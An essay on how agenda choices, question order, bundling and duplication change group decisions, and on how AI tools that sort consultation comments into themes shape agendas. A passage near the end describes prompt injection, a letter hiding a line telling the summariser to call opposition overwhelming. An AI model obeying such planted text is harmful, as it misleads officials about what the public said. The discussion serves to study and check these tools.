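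The result can change even when two agendas describe the same decision. In 1991 the German parliament debated whether to move from Bonn to Berlin. Cariani, Pauly and Snyder (2008), in *Decision framing in judgment aggregation*, imagine a committee of three that has to choose one of the two cities for the parliament and one for the government. One member wants to move both, one only the parliament, and one only the government. The committee could vote on whether the parliament should move, whether the government should move, and whether the two should be in the same city. The answers to any two of these questions determine the third, so the committee needs only two votes.

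| Questions put to the vote | Majority answers | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Move the parliament? Move the government? | Yes, yes | Both move |
| Move the parliament? Keep them in one city? | Yes, no | Only the parliament moves |
| Move the government? Keep them in one city? | Yes, no | Only the government moves |

Leaving out a question can also break a tie. Under the median rule, which picks the consistent position with the fewest disagreements, three of the city's positions tie at 1.4 million disagreements. If the city never asks about q, accepting p and rejecting r produces 800,000 disagreements, while accepting both or rejecting both produces 1 million, so the charge fails. Baumeister, Rothe and Selker (2017), in *Strategic Behavior in Judgment Aggregation*, tell a story with the same structure, in which a chief judge could save a colleague from a bribery conviction by dropping the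 question of whether the bribe was a considerable sum.

### What order to ask them in

Groups often settle connected questions one at a time and treat earlier decisions as binding. Suppose the city takes a majority vote on each question unless its earlier answers already settle it. List (2002), in *A Model of Path-Dependence in Decisions over Multiple Propositions*, calls this a priority-to-the-past process, and calls it path-dependent if changing the order of the questions can change the result. The city's three questions have six possible orders, but the result depends only on which question comes last.

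| Last question | Earlier majority votes | Answer they force | Is there a charge? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| r (introduce it) | Accept p, accept q | Accept r | Yes |
| q (charge would work) | Accept p, reject r | Reject q | No |
| p (serious harm) | Accept q, reject r | Reject p | No |

Every order gives a consistent and complete position but overrules the majority on whichever question comes last. An official who wants the charge can put r last, and one who opposes it can put r earlier. If the city votes on r and p first, it also has to declare that a charge would not cut traffic, although 60% of citizens think it would.

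The order of decisions can even produce a result that every member of a group opposes. List, adapting an example of Pettit's, describes a government of three members who all oppose a tax rise. They agree that the government can afford to spend more on any two of education, health care and defence without raising taxes, but not on all three. Each member wants to increase a different two of these budgets, so each increase has the support of two members. If the government first rules out a tax rise and then approves more money for education and health care, it has to reject the increase for defence despite that majority support. If it votes on spending first, it approves all three increases and then has to raise taxes, against the wishes of every member.

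List proves that some proposition will pass in one order and fail in another exactly when the answers the group would give to each proposition in isolation can't all be true together. An inconsistent set of answers contains one consistent part that implies some proposition and another that implies its negation, so the part that comes first prevails. In the city, the majority accepts p and q, which together imply r, but it also accepts not r.

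A milder form of path dependence can remain even when the separate answers are consistent. With a threshold above two-thirds, for example, p and q can pass while neither r nor not r does. Starting with p and q then commits the city to the charge, but if it starts with r, it reaches no decision on the charge and moves on.

An individual can avoid path dependence by holding consistent views and accepting what follows from them. A group can't always do so, even if every member is consistent. Suppose an agenda contains two propositions and their conjunction, and a method counts everyone equally and forms the group's initial answer to every proposition in the same way. List shows that no such method gives a complete result that is the same in every order for every combination of individual views. This follows from List and Pettit's impossibility theorem, and the problem can be avoided in similar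 ways. For example, if citizens' opinions line up along a single dimension, every order leads to the view of the person in the middle.

Even if a group always uses the same order, path dependence can let people gain by misreporting their views on early questions. In the government that rules out a tax rise first, one member wants more money for both health care and defence, but cares most about defence. By voting against the health care increase, she defeats it and keeps the money free for defence. List proves that with majority voting, nobody has such an incentive if every order would give the same result, provided that people prefer results closer to their own views.

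### Counting the same claim twice

People rarely make the same point in the same words. If one resident writes that exhaust fumes are making her daughter ill and another writes that the air on the ring road is dangerous, a summariser may list these as two propositions. Near-duplicates appear even when participants write short statements for others to vote on. For example, the moderators of Taiwan's Polis conversation about Uber had to remove repetitive statements.

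Duplicates matter under the median rule because, if citizens answer both versions of a claim the same way, each disagreement about it counts twice. The table shows each total, in thousands, as the sum of the disagreements on p, q and r, in that order.

| City's position | Each claim listed once | p and q listed twice | r listed twice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accept p, q and r | 400 + 400 + 600 = 1,400 | 800 + 800 + 600 = **2,200** | 400 + 400 + 1,200 = 2,000 |
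| Accept only p | 400 + 600 + 400 = 1,400 | 800 + 1,200 + 400 = 2,400 | 400 + 600 + 800 = **1,800** |
| Accept only q | 600 + 400 + 400 = 1,400 | 1,200 + 800 + 400 = 2,400 | 600 + 400 + 800 = **1,800** |
| Accept none | 600 + 600 + 400 = 1,600 | 1,200 + 1,200 + 400 = 2,800 | 600 + 600 + 800 = 2,000 |

Listing each premise twice makes adopting the charge the closest position, with 2.2 million disagreements against 2.4 million for accepting only p or only q. If the conclusion is listed twice instead, two positions tie for closest, and both reject the charge. With these citizens, the charge passes whenever p and q each have more entries than r, and fails whenever either has fewer than r.

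Duplicating a question has the same effect as giving it more weight. Baumeister and colleagues describe a version of the distance measure in which the weight of each question is chosen explicitly. If a summariser lists one claim in three wordings and another in only one, the first claim gets more weight even though nobody chose to give it more. Duplication affects other rules less. Under the premise-based procedure, for example, an exact copy of p gets the same votes as p, so adding it doesn't change the result.

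### Which rules resist a change of agenda?

Dietrich asks whether any reasonable method could prevent such reversals. The analysis covers a system of aggregation rules, one for each agenda the agenda-setter could choose, and distinguishes three kinds of protection.

A system has *basic agenda-insensitivity* if any two agendas that share a proposition lead to the same answer on it. This requires independence, which the premise-based procedure violates. With all three propositions on the agenda, the procedure adopts the charge in the original city but rejects it in the variant where all 600,000 opponents of the charge also reject p and q. But if r is the only proposition on the agenda, the same people want the charge in both cities, so any rule must give both the same answer. In one of the cities, then, the answer on r changes with the agenda. The same argument applies to any rule that violates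 independence.

Independence alone does not guarantee basic agenda-insensitivity. A city that took majority votes on single questions but obeyed the mayor on longer agendas would satisfy independence on every agenda, yet adding p and q to the agenda could still reverse its answer on r. Dietrich therefore adds a condition called coherence, which requires that when an agenda grows, at least some views people could hold on the new questions would leave the old answers unchanged. Independence and coherence together are equivalent to basic agenda-insensitivity.

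Basic agenda-insensitivity doesn't cover the choice between voting on p and q and voting on r. Those two agendas share no proposition, so majority voting can satisfy the condition even though they lead the city to opposite decisions on the charge. *Full agenda-insensitivity* also covers whatever the group's answers imply, which makes it far too demanding. Answers to any two questions imply answers about their combinations, such as whether both claims are true, and the rule would have to treat each combination independently too. Once an agenda has two questions, even unrelated ones, the only rules left are dictatorships and rules that give the same result whatever people think.

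*Focal agenda-insensitivity* protects only judgments that everybody shares, whether stated or implied. Dietrich proves that it is equivalent to implicit consensus preservation, assuming that a group whose members agree on everything adopts their common view. Implicit consensus preservation requires the group to accept any claim that follows from each member's own judgments on the agenda.

Suppose that 400,000 citizens accept p, q and r, 300,000 accept only p and 300,000 accept only q. Nobody has voted on whether at least one of p and q is true, but every citizen's views imply this. A unanimity rule, which accepts a proposition only if all citizens do, rejects all three and so contradicts this implicit consensus. Dietrich shows that a rule preserves implicit consensus if and only if it always adopts the complete judgment set of some member of the group, though not necessarily the same member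 each time. If the group adopts a set that nobody holds, it contradicts an implicit consensus that this set is wrong.

Perhaps a group need not respect every consensus of this kind. Cariani and colleagues discuss the economist Klaus Nehring's objection that people can unanimously support a contrived "either-or" claim without agreeing on anything of substance. If half the city believes only that pollution does serious harm and the other half believes only that a charge would work, everyone accepts that at least one of these claims is true, but for different reasons.

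Implicit consensus preservation alone allows democratic rules, such as adopting the judgment set that most citizens hold. But Dietrich's main theorem shows that for groups of three or more, a rule that also satisfies independence, accepts every profile and gives consistent and complete answers must be a dictatorship on almost all agendas. The exceptions are agendas with no more than two questions and "nested" agendas, whose propositions follow from one another in a single chain. For example, asking whether the daily charge should be at most £5, at most £10 or at most £15 gives a nested agenda, and majority voting on it produces the view of the person in the middle.

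This theorem also applies to the road charge, where it rules out the oligarchies and the unanimity rule that earlier theorems left possible. If one member of an oligarchy accepts only p, another accepts only q, and every other citizen agrees with one of them, the oligarchy rejects both claims and adopts a position that nobody holds. So if the city adopts the common view when everyone agrees on everything, it can't have both basic and focal agenda-insensitivity on this agenda without a dictator. The dictator would also decide votes on p and q alone, provided that the agenda-setter could have added r.

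These theorems establish that opportunities for manipulation exist, in the sense that some change of agenda would reverse some answer for some profile. They don't establish how often this happens or whether anyone exploits it. Dietrich doesn't model what agenda-setters want, but considers it clear that such opportunities will lead to manipulation under many plausible assumptions about their motives. Even without a manipulator, the result wouldn't necessarily be neutral, because an accidental duplicate shifts the totals as much as a deliberate one.

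### When the order changes one person's answer

Dietrich assumes that each person's views stay the same whatever the agenda, and notes that agenda-setters would have further opportunities if they didn't. List's model shows how such changes could happen. Imagine someone who finds each of these claims plausible when considering it alone:

- Young people should be free to decide their own plans after school.
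- If they should be free to do so, compulsory national service is not justifiable.
- National service reduces crime among young people.
- If it reduces crime, it is justifiable.

Someone who starts with the first two claims concludes that national service is unjustifiable, and then has to reject the last claim. If the same person starts with the last two claims instead, they conclude that national service is justifiable. Each step is valid, and the person's initial inclinations are the same in both cases.

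In *Framing as Path Dependence* (2004), Natalie Gold and Christian List used this idea to explain framing effects, in which people answer the same question differently when its presentation changes. They argue that a framing effect occurs when the presentation changes the order in which a person considers the relevant propositions, and the different orders lead to different decisions. Order can change the decision when the person's initial inclinations contain a hidden inconsistency. A consultation form that opened with asthma could therefore get different answers about the road charge from one that opened with the cost of commuting, even if both gave the same facts. A summariser that recorded every answer perfectly would still reproduce the form's effect.

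Wording can also change which procedure people think is fair. Bonnefon (2009), in *Behavioral evidence for framing effects in the resolution of the doctrinal paradox*, showed 260 people the opinions of seven experts about an employee. Four experts thought the employee was competent and four thought the employee was motivated, but only two thought both. Participants read an argument for voting on each quality separately and one for voting on the combination, then gave their own verdict. Later they saw the same pattern of opinions with the words "incompetent" and "unmotivated" instead. With the positive wording, 61% reached the verdict that followed from separate votes, compared with 45% with the negative wording.

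In a second experiment, Bonnefon asked another 244 people whether an employee was competent *or* motivated. The share who followed the vote on the combination fell from 57% with the positive wording to 44% with the negative one. In both experiments, most people chose the verdict that was kinder to the employee. Everyone saw the positive version first, so the order may have contributed to the drop, although Bonnefon considers this unlikely. The results suggest that a city can't settle the choice between procedures by asking residents which they prefer, because their answer may depend on whether the example is about "cleaner air" or "a new tax on drivers".

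### Combining questions into packages

An agenda-setter can also change the result by combining several questions into one vote. Suppose the city is considering three logically unrelated measures: a road charge, higher parking fees and a lower speed limit. Of the million citizens, 400,000 oppose all three, and three groups of 200,000 each support a different pair. Each measure then has 40% support and fails on its own. But if citizens must accept or reject all three together, and they vote yes when they support at least half of the measures, the package passes with 60%. An official could then truthfully report that most residents back the package, even though 60% of them oppose each measure in it.

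This is a larger version of a five-person example of the Ostrogorski paradox in *Bundling Attacks in Judgment Aggregation* (Alon, Falik and colleagues, 2013). The paper studies a chair who wants every measure to pass and can divide the list into any packages. In its statistical model, each voter agrees with the chair on each issue with the same probability, independently of other voters and issues. If that probability is at least one half and the list is long enough, some division almost always passes every measure. This holds even at exactly one half, where about half the measures would fail in separate votes. If the probability is below one half, the chair almost certainly can't use packages to pass even one measure, unless there are very few voters relative to the number of issues.

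That second result is less reassuring than it sounds. In the city, only 40% of citizens support each measure, yet the package passes because their views on the measures are related, with everyone supporting either none or exactly two. If 40% had supported each measure independently, only about 35% would have supported two or more, and the package would have failed. Alon and colleagues also show that, whatever the pattern of opinion, no set of packages can pass everything if fewer than a quarter of all the individual answers agree with the chair.

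Bundling issues into packages can be useful when a group has too many to decide one by one. Jones, Chervenak and Christakis find in *It Is Easy For Multi-Issue Bundles To Advance Anti-Democratic Agendas* that bundling saves time and generally has positive outcomes for the group. However, people lose the chance to express a preference on each issue.

### How hard is it to find the right agenda?

Computer scientists have asked whether the difficulty of the calculation might protect groups from agenda-setters. Alon and colleagues prove that finding a set of packages that passes every measure is NP-hard, so no known method solves all large cases quickly. Baumeister and colleagues report a result by Ronald de Haan that, under the median rule, deciding whether a chair can obtain a desired answer by adding or removing questions is, as far as anyone knows, even harder. Part of the difficulty is that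 computing the median rule's result for even one long agenda can be hard.

These results offer limited protection because they describe the worst cases. In the statistical model of bundling, Alon and colleagues find that successful packages are easy to find whenever they are likely to exist. *Complexity Results and Algorithms for Manipulation and Bribery in Judgment Aggregation*, by Conati, Niskanen and colleagues, develops practical methods for hard problems of misreporting and bribery. The road charge has only three questions, so an official could compare every agenda by hand.

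A more serious obstacle is that the chair of the central bank has to know how members will vote before choosing the questions, and most chairs can only guess. A summariser that reads every letter before listing the claims already has that information, whether or not it is designed to use it.

### Can choosing an agenda be legitimate?

Someone has to choose an agenda, and some choices are better than others. In the road charge example, citizens' views on the charge rest on their views on p and q. An order that ends with q reverses this reasoning, because the city would reject a factual claim about traffic to fit a policy decision. An order that starts with p and q follows the citizens' reasoning, even though it leads to a charge that most of them oppose.

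List gives several circumstances in which earlier answers should plausibly constrain later ones. The earlier propositions may be logically more basic, or better supported by evidence. The law may require courts to follow precedent. A government may lose credibility if it breaks a commitment, or may find it too expensive to reverse a decision. These reasons for the order don't depend on which result the agenda-setter prefers.

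Cariani and colleagues see no reason to think that every decision problem has some propositions that are more fundamental than others. In the choice between Bonn and Berlin, whether to keep the parliament and the government together seems as basic a question as where either should sit. They accept that a group may agree on its premises before voting. A rule that gives the same result for all equivalent sets of premises is most valuable when a group lacks the ability or opportunity to do this, and a million people who write separate letters have little opportunity.

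Cariani and colleagues prove, however, that such a rule generally can't treat everyone equally if it must answer every question. It can if the group may leave some questions open, but even then there are few rules to choose from.

A change in the agenda can sometimes justify a change in the result. If the city first asks only about the charge and then adds p and q, it learns why people oppose the charge, and officials might reasonably change their plans. Listing r twice, or moving it to the front, gives them no reason to change the decision.

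## Who sets the agenda when a model sorts comments into themes?

In many consultations, a government asks open questions instead of presenting a list of propositions. Software sorts the answers into themes and counts them, and someone writes a report. Several people and programs still shape the agenda in turn, though few of those people would call their work agenda-setting.

One resident blamed the ring road for her daughter's asthma but expected drivers to go around any charging zone. Either claim can get lost at any stage between the city's question and the first sentence of its report.

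### Who decides at each stage

The UK government's Consult tool has supported 38 live consultations in 10 departments, according to the Government Digital Service's *Innovation and prototyping*. One of them, on disability benefits, ran from March to June 2025. The Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025), written by the team that built the tool, describes how it worked in that consultation.

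Britain's Department for Transport developed its own consultation analysis tool with the Alan Turing Institute and has used it on 200,000 responses. The department's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) describes the method in some detail.

The American example comes from Bowling Green, Kentucky, where residents of the surrounding county posted ideas for its future on Polis and voted on them in February and March 2025. Sensemaker, a tool from Google's Jigsaw unit, then sorted the ideas. Innovation Engine's *We Asked. You answered* (2025) reports that 7,890 people cast 1,034,868 votes. Google Cloud's *Warren County, KY is shaping its 25 year plan with Google AI* describes the turnout as equivalent to one in ten residents of Bowling Green, but the county has about 150,000 people, so about one in 19 county residents took part.

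| Choice | Consult (disability benefits) | CAT (transport) | Sensemaker (Bowling Green) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Question | Officials wrote 17 | Officials | Organisers asked what the area could become |
| First list of themes | Topic-modelling software | Several passes by Gemini models | A Gemini model |
| Final list | Policy team can add, edit or remove themes | Officials can do the same after reading a random sample | Sensemaker's 12 topics and 70 subtopics |
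| Matching comments to themes | Language models, with people checking many of the results | Majority vote among models, with optional checks | A Gemini model |
| Themes in the report | Ten commonest for each question | Officials choose | All subtopics, including some with fewer than ten ideas |
| Summary text | Officials | Officials | Sensemaker, marked with an asterisk |

Where the table names a model, the decision depends on both the model's training and its prompt. Officials write the parts of CAT's prompt that give background on the consultation and define key terms. The developers write the rest, and they found that minor changes in wording affected the results and that they had to rework the prompts whenever they changed models. A software update that nobody in the city requested could therefore change the themes produced from the same letters.

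### What the sponsor asks

The sponsor chooses the question before a model reads any comments. The UK consultation concerned Personal Independence Payment (PIP), a benefit that helps disabled people with extra costs. Ministers had proposed a stricter test, under which some people would lose the benefit. They asked what support the government could provide for those people, but not whether to introduce the test.

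People answered the missing question anyway, in their responses to the questions that were asked. The Department for Work and Pensions' *Government Response to the Pathways to Work Consultation* (2025) reports that 52% of responses to one question called for keeping the existing rules. (It counts 5,917 such responses, which is 47% of the 12,526 it reports for the question, so the 52% must be based on a smaller total.) The next question asked how to improve health and care services for people who would lose Personal Independence Payment, and 42% of responses opposed taking it away.

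Disability Rights UK's *DWP launches entirely bogus Green Paper consultation* relays a complaint by another group, Benefits and Work, that the Department for Work and Pensions had refused to consult on almost everything that mattered most to claimants. A campaigning platform sent its members two surveys with its own questions, which brought in 32,788 of the consultation's 47,983 responses. One question asked how losing Personal Independence Payment (PIP) would affect the respondent or someone they cared for. Like the department's questions, which invited ideas for support, this one invites a particular kind of answer, in this case accounts of harm.

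Suppose the city asked only what help it should give drivers who will have to pay the road charge. All 600,000 people who oppose the charge would have to go off topic to say so. They could do that in a free-text answer but not on a multiple-choice form, and their answers would count only if the analysts chose to report them. The department did report such answers, although it noted that the policy was not part of the consultation.

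Bowling Green's organisers asked a much more open question, and residents could raise whatever they liked. But asking what a place could become encourages people to post wishes. Someone can say the area needs a new concert venue without saying what the county should give up to pay for it.

### How a comment becomes a theme

The resident's comment could go under "air quality", "doubts about the charge", "traffic on side streets" or "road charge". The last is only a topic, so filing her comment there would lose both her claims.

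Human analysts make this choice too, and often differently. When the Department for Transport tested CAT on old consultations, it found that some analysts had used very broad themes, such as "Benefits (general)", where the tool distinguished several specific benefits. Neither level of detail is wrong, but the choice changes which issues appear on the agenda.

Merging can also hide a choice between policies. Officials asked how the benefit system could help people to try work without worrying about their benefits. The most common theme, "Flexible Support and Benefit Adjustment", appeared in 1,657 responses. It covers both trial periods in work and a gradual reduction of benefits as earnings rise. These are separate measures with different costs, and the total doesn't show how many people wanted each one.

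When a model splits a subject between two topics, one of them can rank lower in the summary. Sensemaker put 21 ideas about homelessness under Housing and another 59, on homelessness and social services, under Public Safety & Services. The Bowling Green summary lists topics roughly from the most ideas to the fewest, with Environment & Sustainability (325 ideas) just ahead of Housing (283). If Sensemaker had put those 59 ideas under Housing too, Housing would have had 342 and ranked above Environment & Sustainability. Whether homelessness is mainly a shortage of homes or a matter for public services is a political question, and the way the model sorted the ideas determined how the summary treated it.

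The number of ideas is an odd measure of importance because it counts the different suggestions people made, not how many people supported them. If a hundred residents each propose a different music venue, the count rises by a hundred, but it doesn't change when a thousand residents vote for an existing idea about flooding.

Theme names can also frame the same view differently. Calls to keep PIP appear under "Maintain Current PIP Criteria" for one question and "Opposition to PIP Removal" for the next. The first name presents these people as defending a policy and the second as resisting a change. Bonnefon's experiments on positive and negative wording suggest that a theme's name could affect how officials respond to it, though the experiments didn't involve summaries of public comments.

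Officials then review the list. CAT's reviewers may remove themes "deemed unimportant from a policy perspective", and Consult's policy team can remove any theme. Nesta, which tested an advisory label for public-sector AI tools on Consult, says the tool gives policy makers control over which themes to use. This review is a useful safeguard against a model's mistakes, but not against the policy team, which may have drafted the proposal that people are commenting on. If the mayor's staff regard the charge as settled, they can drop "don't introduce it" as irrelevant and leave only suggestions for how to run it.

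### What falls below the line and what comes first

The tables in the UK report list ten themes for each question and group the rest under "Other", together with answers that made no substantive point. "Other" accounts for 25% to 40% of responses to each of the first four questions. The department says it will consider the less common points too, but the tables don't show what they were.

Consult's evaluators also compared the ranking of themes before and after people had corrected the tool's work, to find out whether errors would change the main findings. On average, themes moved by half a place, and none moved by more than three. The evaluators left out themes that appeared in fewer than 5% of responses, because small changes in their counts could cause large changes in rank. If everyone in a city of a million responded, the comparison could leave out a theme raised by almost 50,000 people.

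CAT keeps some rare points that a threshold would remove. It searches for "golden insights", which only a few people mention but which are highly relevant to policy. Across 32 questions in live use, reviewers ended up with 749 golden insights and 480 main themes. However, the model first selects which points are relevant to policy, and officials may then drop its suggestions.

The last step is choosing what opens the summary, and many readers will read no further. In the UK report's executive summary, the paragraph on benefit reform opens with calls for more investment in the National Health Service, especially in mental health support, and for changes to how officials assess PIP claims. Each of these themes appeared in less than a fifth of responses to the two questions about losing PIP. The most common theme in both, the call to keep the existing rules, appears in the paragraph's final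 sentence. One innocent explanation is that the government had dropped the stricter test while the consultation was still open, so the point was no longer urgent. The detailed pages on both questions also put the call to keep the rules first. Still, someone who read only the start of the summary would get the wrong idea of what people had mainly said.

In Bowling Green, the model wrote the highlights itself. The one on arts and culture says the conversation "showed strong support" for expanding the offerings. Most of the others say only that statements "called for" or "emphasized" something, so readers can't tell how many ideas they describe. None of the highlights gives a number. Innovation Engine advises readers to verify the conclusions before using them for decisions, and it made the full data public, which makes that possible.

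### How do human analysts compare?

The Department for Transport ran the more demanding test of whether a model finds the same themes as people. Human analysts had drawn up 165 themes from about 9,100 responses to 11 questions. CAT analysed the same responses without access to their work and found 124 of the 165 themes, or 75%. The share ranged from 57% to 85% across questions. Another language model matched the two sets of themes, and it scored 0.8 out of 1 against human judgments.

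The 75% figure is hard to judge because there is no comparable figure for humans. The department found no case, in the studies it reviewed, of two teams separately listing the themes in the same comments and then comparing their lists. Analysts usually agree on one list together. Two teams working separately might well share fewer than three-quarters of their themes.

Half of CAT's themes matched nothing on the human list. The department says the analysts may have missed these themes or seen them but thought them unimportant, or the model may have invented them. The test didn't show which explanation was right. The tool widens the agenda if the analysts missed most of these themes, but adds opinions nobody expressed if the model invented most of them.

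Matching comments to themes is easier to measure, but the result depends on whether people see the model's answers first. When they hadn't seen them, CAT scored 0.75 on F1, the measure of agreement used in earlier tests of Consult. When researchers started from CAT's answers and corrected them, it scored 0.93. Some of the difference is probably due to people accepting CAT's answers, but not all of it, because the two tests used different consultations.

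Consult's main result comes from its evaluation on the benefits consultation, in which 125 people reviewed 87,738 answers. They left the tool's choice of themes unchanged 73% of the time, while two reviewers of the same answer agreed completely 65% of the time. The corresponding F1 scores were 0.816 and 0.710. The Incubator for AI concludes that people agree with the tool more than they agree with each other.

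But every reviewer started with the tool's answer on the screen, and half of the reviews took 19 seconds or less. Suppose two people each change 27% of the tool's answers, independently and in different ways. Each agrees with the tool 73% of the time, but they agree with each other only when neither has changed the answer, which is about 53% of the time (0.73 × 0.73). In this design, a tool can therefore beat the human benchmark without being more accurate than a person working from scratch.

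Reviewers added 19,047 themes and removed 6,498, so Consult missed themes more often than it wrongly assigned them. CAT made the opposite error in its blind test, assigning themes that analysts had not. A city that switched from one tool to the other might see measured support for every theme rise or fall even if the comments stayed the same.

Consult's evaluators checked the list of themes only indirectly. Reviewers could tick "None of the above" when a comment raised a point that was not on the list, and they did so for 4.5% of answers. This suggests that the list had no large omissions, but the check would not detect a theme that is too broad. The comment about asthma and charging zones, for example, fits under "road charge", so a reviewer would have no reason to tick the box.

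The tool did worse at first on the campaign surveys, which supplied more than two-thirds of all responses. Its F1 scores against two reviewers were about 0.46 and 0.42, and the reviewers scored 0.48 against each other. In a second round with a single reviewer, its score rose to 0.86. The Incubator for AI calls this encouraging but doesn't explain the increase.

### Steering and accident

An official who wants the road charge can steer a theme report by asking about details instead of the principle, telling the model to look for "practical suggestions", removing an awkward theme or mentioning it only in the last sentence. Each of these could also happen without any intent to steer. A civil servant may ask about details because ministers have already decided the principle, and a model may merge two themes because their wording is similar. The finished report can look the same either way, so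 it is poor evidence of anyone's motives.

Participants can try to steer the result too. Lazar and Manuali (2024), in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, warn that when a decision matters enough, people will have an incentive to manipulate the model, for example through prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in text the model reads. A letter about the road charge could contain a line telling the summariser to describe opposition as overwhelming, which human analysts would notice and probably dismiss.

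Political slant in the model itself would be harder to notice. Lazar and Manuali think the well-documented political biases of language models are likely to interfere with summaries that should be neutral. They infer this from how models behave elsewhere rather than from measurements of slant in summaries. They also cite a 2023 attempt to summarise public comments to a US government agency, in which models often changed the meaning in subtle but significant ways. Models have improved a great deal since then, and such changes are slant only if they tend to favour one side.

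One-sided errors distort the result far more than random ones. In the city, 60% of residents accept q. If a model misread one letter in ten on each side, reported support would fall only to 58%, and q would keep its majority unless the model misread half of all letters. But if the model misread only letters that accept q, misreading just over one in six of them would turn the majority into a minority. That is about a tenth of all letters, so the two cases would have about the same overall accuracy score.

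Both British evaluations checked whether errors fell more heavily on some groups than others. Reviewers changed Consult's answers for 27.0% of responses from people who reported a disability or health condition and 27.6% from those who did not. CAT's accuracy showed no consistent pattern by age, sex, education, ethnicity, disability or first language, although few respondents were over 70 and all came from an online panel. These results are evidence against bias towards particular demographic groups, but comparing error rates between supporters and opponents of a policy would test more directly for slant.

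### A wider agenda or more concentrated power?

The best argument for using models to sort comments into themes is that they can process every response. The Department for Transport's guidance recommends that human analysts draw up their themes from a sample of 100 to 200 responses. If analysts read 200 random letters from the million about the road charge, the objection of the city's 2,000 disabled residents would appear in the sample only about a third of the time. A model given all million letters will at least process that objection, though it may still merge it into another theme.

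Lower analysis costs also change who takes part. Doug Gorman, who heads the county government around Bowling Green, told PBS that an ordinary town hall meeting attracts 23 people, about 20 of them unhappy. Nearly 8,000 people gave their views online because the organisers could afford to process them. These people were volunteers, so they may differ from their neighbours. PBS's *What Could BG Be Goes Nationwide* reports that We the People, a national project inspired by the Bowling Green conversation, instead chose about 2,500 people at random, with five from every congressional district.

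Lazar and Manuali agree that better processing of public comments could lower the burden of taking part and bring more views to the surface, provided that the summaries are accurate and free of ideological skew. But they worry about replacing human summarisers with a single model, which can repeat the same bias in every consultation it handles. A human who distorts the record can be held to account, and because each one reads only a limited number of letters, the biases of many summarisers are likely to cancel out. *Agora*, which teaches consensus-finding with AI personas, mentions a related concern from earlier research about an "excessive concentration of interpretive power".

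Consult's planned rollout across all departments is one reason to take this worry seriously. According to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Government built Humphrey AI tool reviews responses to consultation*, officials will always review the themes but will no longer read every response in major consultations. If the tool tends to merge objections on principle with complaints about detail, it will do so in transport, welfare and health consultations.

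However, the comparison with human analysts is less one-sided than Lazar and Manuali suggest. Civil servants in one department share a minister, a policy and often a professional outlook, so their biases may not cancel out either. The tools also move less power from people to models than it might seem, because in both British systems officials write the questions, approve the themes and write the report. But officials lose the experience of reading the letters, and an analyst who read them might have noticed that the list of themes was wrong.

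Models can have more influence when a theme report determines what people discuss next. In Recursive Public, a project that built on Taiwan's online consultations, participants gave their views on AI policy through Polis. A language model grouped their arguments, and a tool called Talk to the City placed similar arguments close together on a map. As Lazar and Manuali describe it, this produced a list of priorities, and participants then deliberated on one of them in depth. If the grouping had left out an argument, participants would have been less likely to discuss it in the next round.

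### What officials did with the themes

It is hard to trace a decision back to a theme report. *Government built AI Consult saves thousands of staff days* (Horton, 2025) reports that the water industry review that used Consult informed the government's decision to abolish Ofwat, the water regulator for England and Wales, but we can't tell from this whether any theme changed anyone's mind.

In other cases, ministers made the main decision before the analysis of responses was published. The Scottish Government's *Regulation and licensing of non-surgical cosmetic procedures* reports on Consult's first live use. Ministers had already announced a bill when they published the report, so the responses could affect the bill's contents but not whether there would be one. British ministers dropped the stricter test for PIP before the consultation had closed, months before the department published its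 count of people who opposed the test.

The steps from themes to plan are clearest in Bowling Green. Before the online conversation began, about 100 volunteers had formed eight groups on subjects including housing, tourism, talent and "storytelling". They read the public results, combined them with their own ideas and sent in recommendations. The BG2050 Initiative's *BG2050 Strategic Plan* (2026) condenses the recommendations into nine priorities.

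The plan includes some popular ideas. One is redeveloping the riverfront, which Gorman said had over 80% positive feedback, as Bowling Green Daily News' *What Could BG Be?* reports. Another is new entertainment venues, the subject of more ideas than any other. But the plan's priorities follow the volunteers' groups more closely than Sensemaker's topics. The first priority is to tell a consistent story about the area, and the next two are to attract new kinds of talent and support start-up companies. Roads and traffic, the third-largest subtopic with 209 ideas, do not appear in any of the nine priorities' titles.

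The model therefore had less control over the final agenda than its role in the public report might suggest. The volunteers and Innovation Engine, a local consultancy, had more. Innovation Engine helped create the conversation, published the results and then, with guidance from a steering committee, turned the groups' recommendations into the nine priorities.

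## Which checks can expose or limit hidden choices?

Officials, volunteers and a language model all shaped the Bowling Green plan, and nobody can tell from the finished document which of their choices mattered. One way to find out is to change one choice, rerun the process and see whether the result changes.

Nobody knows the right summary of a million letters, so a model's summary can't be tested by comparing it with a correct answer. Metamorphic testing, a method from software engineering, instead changes the input in a controlled way and checks whether the new output relates to the old one as it should, as *Not as Sweet by Another Name* (2026) explains. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) lists many examples. Shuffling an article's paragraphs or paraphrasing it should leave the result equivalent, while adding a negation should change it.

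### Changing one thing at a time

| Test | What it can detect | What it misses | Main cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reorder the letters | Extra weight for letters in certain positions | Bias that is the same in every order | Many runs, because one shuffle proves little |
| Remove duplicates | Copies that count as extra people | Copies that someone has reworded | Checking who sent each letter |
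| Paraphrase the question in the model's instructions | Dependence on the wording of the instructions | The effect of the original wording on residents | Little |
| Add or drop propositions | Dependence on the agenda | Propositions that nobody thought of | Choosing what to add or drop |
| Use another model | Choices peculiar to one model | Errors that the models share | People to examine the differences |

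To find out whether the consultation form itself influenced residents, the city would have to send differently worded forms to randomly chosen groups, because no test on the finished letters can show this.

A model's output varies even when the request stays the same, so each test needs repeats of the unchanged request as a baseline. *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?* (Du, 2026) asked three models to choose one of five options for two people with conflicting ratings. Repeating the request changed the choice in 8% of cases for GPT-5.6 Sol, 10% for Qwen 3.6 Plus and 20% for Claude Sonnet 5.

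Auditors should also compare verdicts rather than wording, because automatic measures can give conflicting results on whether order matters, as they did in Ma's test on news summaries.

Comparing models exposes more differences over themes than over support and opposition. Najera and colleagues gave four models 1,260 comments on food-assistance rules, and each model identified support or opposition correctly about 93% to 96% of the time. But when the models named the main argument in their own words, all four matched on only 18 comments. One model labeled a convenience-store worker's letter "inventory waste," while two others labeled it "small business impact." Both labels are reasonable, but they would put different issues on the agenda.

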